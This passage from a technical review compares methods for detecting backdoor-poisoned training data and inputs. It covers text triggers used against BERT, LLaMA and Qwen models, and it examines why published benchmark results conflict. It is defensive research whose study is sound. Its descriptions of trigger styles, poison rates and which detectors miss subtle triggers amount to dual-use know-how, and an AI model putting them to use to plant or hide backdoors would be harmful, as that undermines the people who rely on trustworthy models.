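| Recognising spoken commands | Small convolutional network | A cough | 3% | 97.3% | 0.13% |
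| Recognising spoken digits | AudioNet | Random noise | 1% | 94.7% | 0.27% |
| Rating film reviews as positive or negative | Text CNN | A misspelled word | 3% | 99.4% | 0.17% |
| Sorting questions into six types | Two-layer LSTM | The word "Do" at the start | 1% | 95.4% | 0.38% |
| Estimating age from a face | ResNeXt-50 | A white square | 1% | 100% | 0.04% |

The results are consistently good, though those on spoken digits and questions are slightly below the 95.52% minimum that Gao and colleagues claim in their abstract. The bigger weakness is that they tested no other detector on these datasets. Each result also covers only one simple trigger.

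Age estimation is a regression task, in which the model predicts a number instead of a class. The attacker set the age on every poisoned photograph to 50. Gao and colleagues say that no earlier detector can handle regression tasks. The claim is clearly true of methods that search each class for two groups, but it may be too strong for ASSET, which found poisoned images without labels and with an arbitrary number of model outputs.

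Pan and colleagues ran one test of ASSET on text. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to classify the sentiment of short film reviews in the SST-2 dataset. The trigger was a string of rare letter combinations, and the poison rate was 10%. ASSET found every poisoned sample and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones, while Activation Clustering found 79.8% and flagged 18.1%. After filtering with ASSET, the ASR was 10.3%, close to the model's ordinary error rate of 8.4%, so the backdoor was probably gone.

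### Recent detectors for poisoned text

Newer text detectors mostly screen inputs to a trained model. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) considers a user who downloads a backdoored language model, has a few clean samples and never sees the training data. Its detector combines two scores. The first is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the average for clean inputs, relative to how much clean features vary. This distance is computed using only the three layers that best separate the classes of clean text.

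The second score measures how the features change from one layer to the next. The detector puts these changes in a matrix, computes its singular values and divides the largest by their sum (s₁/Σs_j). Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give 0.8, meaning most of the change is in one direction, while 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4. Hu and colleagues expect a trigger to push the features in one dominant direction.

The tests covered BERT, BART and two newer models with about three billion parameters each, LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. The triggers were a rare word, a fixed sentence, a particular grammatical structure and a biblical writing style. The new method's AUROC averaged 98.1% over three datasets, compared with 94.6% for the best earlier method. STRIP, the only one of the older image detectors in the comparison, was close to chance at 52.9%.

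The average includes some weak results. For the grammatical trigger on SST-2, Hu and colleagues' detector missed 44% of the poisoned inputs with BERT and 24% with LLaMA. The team also poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than an attacker would usually need, so these tests are weak evidence of how well the detector handles subtler attacks.

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, look for a single word that dominates the prediction. For each token (a word or part of a word), they compute

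score = (attention received − mean attention) × (gradient size / mean gradient size)

Attention measures how strongly the other tokens draw on a token, and the gradient measures how much a small change to that token would affect the model's answer. The score is the token's attention minus the mean, which is always 1, multiplied by its gradient relative to the average. A token with 3 units of attention and four times the average gradient scores (3 − 1) × 4 = 8, while one with 1.2 units and an average gradient scores 0.2. The defence uses the highest score in the text to decide whether to flag it. It then changes one or two characters in the suspicious token so that it no longer works as a trigger.

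This resembles Cognitive Distillation, since both rely on a small part of the input determining the answer. Das and colleagues assume that the trigger is a short, rare word. Their method would probably do worse when the trigger is a grammatical structure or a biblical style, because there is no single word to find.

### Training data for large language models

None of the papers that introduced ASSET, Cognitive Distillation, FCT, SCALE-UP, MSPC, IBD-PSC, PSBD and TeCo includes a test on training data for a large language model. The nearest evidence is ASSET's single test with BERT and STRIP's poor results on LLaMA and Qwen. Neither is a very close match, because BERT is far smaller than current models, and Hu and colleagues used STRIP to screen inputs to text classifiers, not to clean a training set or find backdoors that affect longer answers.

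Several of the methods would need substantial changes to work on text, which can't be brightened or rotated like an image. Cognitive Distillation fades pixels gradually, but a word is either present or absent, so its masks would have to work on the model's internal representation of the words.

Telltale has no such difficulty with text, but it needs many passes through the data. On the film reviews, it used the losses from epochs 36 to 50. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned their language models for only five epochs. In pretraining, developers usually train a large model on most of the text about once, which would leave almost no loss history to analyse.

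ASSET could in principle work on any text, since it needs neither labels nor a particular type of data. The defender would have to train a model on the suspect text, train a second network against it, and find clean text that matches the rest of the dataset. This looks feasible for a small fine-tuning set. Both the computation and finding matching clean text would be serious obstacles for the huge web collections used to train large models from scratch.

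## How far can the published comparisons be trusted?

Published results disagree even for BadNets, one of the easiest attacks to detect. On CIFAR-10 with a 5% poison rate, Pan and colleagues report that STRIP found only 25.4% of the poisoned samples, whereas Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 97.89% for it. The disagreement is reversed for Spectral Signatures. Pan and colleagues report that it found 95.6% of the poisoned samples, whereas Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 62.89%, which isn't far above chance.

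### Why STRIP's results differ

The set-ups differed in several ways:

| | Pan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | TPR and FPR | AUROC |
| Network | ResNet-18 | Average of six, including ResNet-18 |
| Training | 200 epochs | 60 epochs, no data augmentation |
| Images that STRIP overlays | 1,000 clean images | The suspect training data |
| Extra information for Spectral Signatures | Number of poisoned samples, and apparently the target class | None |

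The choice of measure and threshold can't explain the gap by itself. A detector that ranks samples well can still have a low TPR if its threshold is too strict, but STRIP's threshold in Pan and colleagues' test was loose enough to flag 11.5% of the clean samples. Because AUROC can't exceed 1 − FPR × (1 − TPR), STRIP's AUROC in that test was at most 91.4%. A ranking with an AUROC of 97.89% would have found at least 82% of the poisoned samples at the same false positive rate.

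Averaging over six networks could explain the difference only if STRIP did much worse on ResNet-18 than on the others. If STRIP's AUROC on ResNet-18 were 91.4%, its average on the other five would have to be about 99.2%.

Access to clean data should have helped STRIP in Pan and colleagues' test. Huang and colleagues assumed that the defender has no clean images, so their version of STRIP overlaid images from the poisoned training set instead. They found that this change made little difference to STRIP's performance.

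That leaves the training and the details of the attack. Pan and colleagues' other results suggest that STRIP's ranking can change a lot from one trained model to another. In a test that combined BadNets with three other attacks, STRIP found 83.6% of the BadNets samples, although BadNets again poisoned 5% of the dataset and the false positive rate was almost the same (11.2%). With BadNets alone, STRIP found 11% of the poisoned samples when the poison rate was 1% and 97% when it was 20%.

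STRIP also did well on BadNets in tests by Pal and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues, so the 25.4% looks like the unusual result. Nobody has rerun the test with the differences removed one at a time, which would show the cause.

### Why Spectral Signatures' results differ

Huang and colleagues say Spectral Signatures did poorly because it needs the target class, which they did not provide. A defender who does not know the target class has to compare images from all ten classes, and an unusual frog may stand out among frogs as much as a poisoned image does among airplanes.

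In Pan and colleagues' test, Spectral Signatures flagged about 3,750 images. If it had spread these flags evenly across the classes, it could have found at most about 15% of the poisoned samples. It must have concentrated them in the target class, probably because the researchers had specified that class.

Knowing the target class helps a great deal. About a third of the images in that class were poisoned, compared with one in 20 in the whole dataset. Someone who knew the class and flagged 3,750 of its images at random would find about half of the poisoned samples. Both published results may therefore be correct, but Huang and colleagues' figure is closer to what a defender could expect in practice.

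### DBD in another team's tests

DBD, which inspired D-ST, is meant to train models safely on poisoned data. But in Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, attacks on DBD-trained models had an average success rate of 96.40%, almost as high as with no defence.

DBD first trains the feature layers without labels, then uses each sample's loss to decide which labels to trust. Chen and colleagues also tested a simpler baseline that trains the feature layers without labels and then trains the classifier on the whole poisoned dataset. The baseline should be less secure because it trusts every label, yet it left a lower ASR on several attacks:

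| Attack | Simple baseline, ASR | DBD, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.60% | 100% |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 2.72% | 75.21% |
| Trojan | 5.24% | 100% |
| Label-Consistent | 10.76% | 99.87% |
| SIG | 99.02% | 99.71% |

Chen and colleagues suspect that DBD's loss failed to distinguish poisoned samples from clean ones. If so, DBD may have treated many of the attacker's labels as reliable and learned the backdoor in its later training. Unsuitable settings or a mistake in the rerun could also have caused the failure. Unfamiliarity with the method is a less likely cause, since Baoyuan Wu co-wrote both the DBD paper and the one that reports its failure.

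### Choices that affect a comparison

Researchers usually know their own method best and choose its settings for the datasets they test. Huang and colleagues adjusted Cognitive Distillation's main setting for their ImageNet subset but used the official implementations of the older detectors. Pan and colleagues also followed the original papers' settings for other detectors. This is a reasonable way to avoid tuning a rival method badly, but published settings may not suit the new test, as Confusion Training's failure at high poison rates suggests.

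Researchers also adjust the attacks they test. Huang and colleagues found that WaNet's original settings were too weak when the attacker could only supply data, so they enlarged the grid that defines the warp to 32 × 32. They also turned off data augmentation because it can weaken attacks. It is reasonable to test a backdoor that works, but the stronger warp may also be easier to detect. Their AUROC of 95.69% for WaNet therefore may not apply to a fainter warp or to a model trained with ordinary augmentation.

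Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison may be unfair because detectors use clean data differently. ASSET doesn't need labels for its 1,000 clean images, which puts it at a disadvantage against detectors that use the labels. But Activation Clustering and Anti-Backdoor Learning can't use the clean images at all, which favours ASSET. They also gave Confusion Training 1,000 clean images, though they describe it as needing at least 2,000. Judging by Qi and colleagues' tests with smaller sets, this probably led to few extra missed detections but may have added false alarms.

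In their comparison, Chen and colleagues gave every method that needed clean data 1% of the clean training samples, while their own method, D-BR, received none. D-BR's lower attack success rate is more impressive given this disadvantage.

Averages can also cover different tests. Huang and colleagues did not test the frequency detector on GTSRB, because they had trained it on that dataset, or on ImageNet, because the images there have a different resolution. Its average AUROC of 84.6% therefore covers only CIFAR-10, while Cognitive Distillation's 96.5% includes its higher scores on the other datasets. On CIFAR-10 alone, Cognitive Distillation averages 95.6%, so its lead falls from 11.8 to 10.9 points. The difference is small here but could easily be larger in a comparison with closer scores.

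### What 183 papers tested

In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of review common in computer security), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers test defences against backdoors. They collected 181 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at nine leading conferences, four on security and five on AI. They added STRIP and Fine-Pruning because so many other papers use them as baselines.

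CIFAR-10 was the most common dataset, BadNets and Blended were the most common attacks, and most tests used a ResNet. Only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet dataset. A typical paper used three datasets and compared its method with five or six others. The five most common attacks and the five most common baseline defences all dated from 2021 or earlier.

The measures varied too. About 65% of the papers at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported the attack success rate (ASR), but fewer than half of either group reported accuracy on clean images. A defence can reduce the ASR to zero by ruining the classifier, so the ASR means little without the accuracy. About 5% of the papers reported running time, and most did not discuss what happens when the defence is applied to a model or dataset with no backdoor.

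These figures describe backdoor defences in general. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a model after training, and fewer than 5% work entirely before training or combine stages. The percentages could differ for papers on detecting poisoned training data.

Some of the review's summaries are also harsher than its counts justify. The review claims in its introduction that researchers almost never test defences against attackers who know about them, but by its own count about 58% of the papers consider such an attacker. It says in its conclusion that 73% of defences use only MNIST or CIFAR-10, but in its introduction that over 73% use at least one of them. The introduction's figure is more plausible, since most of the papers use three datasets.

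### The same defences at their default settings

Abad and colleagues then tested 16 defences with the default settings in the official code. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, four networks, and five attacks: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus. The defences included Spectral Signatures, SCALE-UP and Anti-Backdoor Learning, but not ASSET, Cognitive Distillation or the two methods built on FCT.

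The table shows their CIFAR-100 results for two of these, averaged over the attacks and networks. Each cell gives the ASR and then the accuracy on clean images, in percent:

| Poison rate | Spectral Signatures | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 / 69.1 | 0.6 / 62.4 |
| 0.5% | 41.4 / 53.6 | 48.6 / 62.2 |
| 1% | 63.5 / 57.9 | 62.4 / 63.2 |
| 5% | 79.6 / 55.0 | 78.0 / 61.2 |
| 20% | 95.3 / 46.5 | 84.3 / 55.5 |

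Neither defence reliably stopped the attacks. The attack success rate rose with the poisoning rate, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the defences detected a smaller share of the poisoned samples, because attacks also tend to become stronger with more poisoned data. The mix of attacks changes too, because Narcissus poisons only the target class, which makes up 1% of CIFAR-100, and so could not be tested at 5% or 20%.

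Defences that worked well on one dataset did not reliably work well on another. Meta-Sift, the method from *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset*, was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet, with an attack success rate of at most 1% and an accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was only 9% to 13%.

To measure this inconsistency, Abad and colleagues calculated how far each defence's ASR on each dataset lay from its average over all datasets:

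MADS = (1/(E|D|)) Σ_e Σ_i |ASR_e,i − μ_e|

E is the number of experiments, |D| the number of datasets, ASR_e,i the attack success rate in experiment e on dataset i, and μ_e the average for that experiment over the datasets. If a defence leaves an ASR of 10%, 20% and 90% on three datasets, the average is 40% and the distances from it are 30, 20 and 50 points, so the score is their mean, 33.3.

A low score means only that the ASR is consistent across datasets. A defence that left an ASR of 90% on every dataset would score 0. Three defences scored close to 0, but two of them reduced accuracy on ImageNet to almost nothing, and the third failed to run on it.

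Results also varied between runs of the same test. In ten runs of BadNets on CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-18 and a poison rate of 0.5%, accuracy on clean images was stable for most defences, but the ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences. A lead of a few points in a single run may therefore be due to chance, especially when the comparison depends on whether a backdoor survives retraining.

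Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably made several defences look worse than they are. Their tests are a fair guide to what a defender would get by running the downloaded code on a new dataset, but a weaker guide to what each method can do after careful tuning. They also did not test any defence against an attack designed to evade it, although they recommend that other researchers do.

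### What the review recommends

Abad and colleagues recommend practices that address most of the problems above. They ask researchers to publish their code, repeat their experiments and report the spread of results as well as the average. Papers should also report running time and the effect on clean accuracy when there is no attack. If researchers tune their own method, they should put the same effort into tuning the methods they compare it with. Otherwise, they should use default settings for every method.

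According to the review, the variety of attacks tested matters more than the number, since two attacks that hide in different ways may reveal more than five with similar patches. Abad and colleagues note that Adaptive-Blend is hard to find in the feature representation but not in the image, while WaNet is the reverse. They also recommend testing easy attacks, because one defence that should have handled BadNets left it with an ASR of 93.8%.

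Following all this advice would require a lot of computation. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time, and many ImageNet runs stopped at a limit of 10 or 24 hours. This may be one reason so many researchers test on small images. Abad and colleagues therefore propose a public list of verified baseline results, so that each team doesn't have to rerun every older method.

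### What a shared test bed can settle

BackdoorBench runs attacks and defences in one code base and publishes the results and trained models. In the July 2024 version, Wu and colleagues had implemented 20 attacks and 32 defences, including Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE, Beatrix, SCAn, STRIP, AGPD, SCALE-UP, TeCo, Anti-Backdoor Learning and DBD. FCT is included through D-ST and D-BR. They had not implemented ASSET, Confusion Training or Cognitive Distillation, though the first two appear in the discussion of related work.

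In the January 2024 version, Wu and colleagues had implemented 16 attacks and 27 defences, but their main tests covered only 12 attacks and 16 defences. They counted 11,492 attack-defence pairs across four networks, four datasets and five poison rates. The July version gives the same total, so it may not include the newly added methods.

Wu and colleagues include only methods that are easy to implement and reproduce. They leave out methods that have too many settings or whose results vary too much between runs, and they are wary of methods with several steps that depend on other algorithms or rules of thumb. This keeps the benchmark reliable but may exclude some more complicated detectors. They don't say whether this is why ASSET is missing, though its two nested loops and separate backdoored model would make it harder to add than Spectral Signatures.

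A shared benchmark also needs a rule for choosing which images to poison. Wu and colleagues count this choice among the data properties a benchmark should examine, along with the poison rate and the trigger's visibility. If the poisoned images are chosen at random, a detector could score higher than it would against the more careful selection that He and colleagues described.

Pan and colleagues found that ASSET catches nearly all BadNets samples, while Yuan and colleagues found that it misses nearly all of them. Adding ASSET to BackdoorBench, which Yuan and Wei from the second team also worked on, would help to resolve this disagreement. Running a public implementation that both teams accepted on both of their networks would show whether ASSET depends so heavily on the network or whether one of the tests went wrong.
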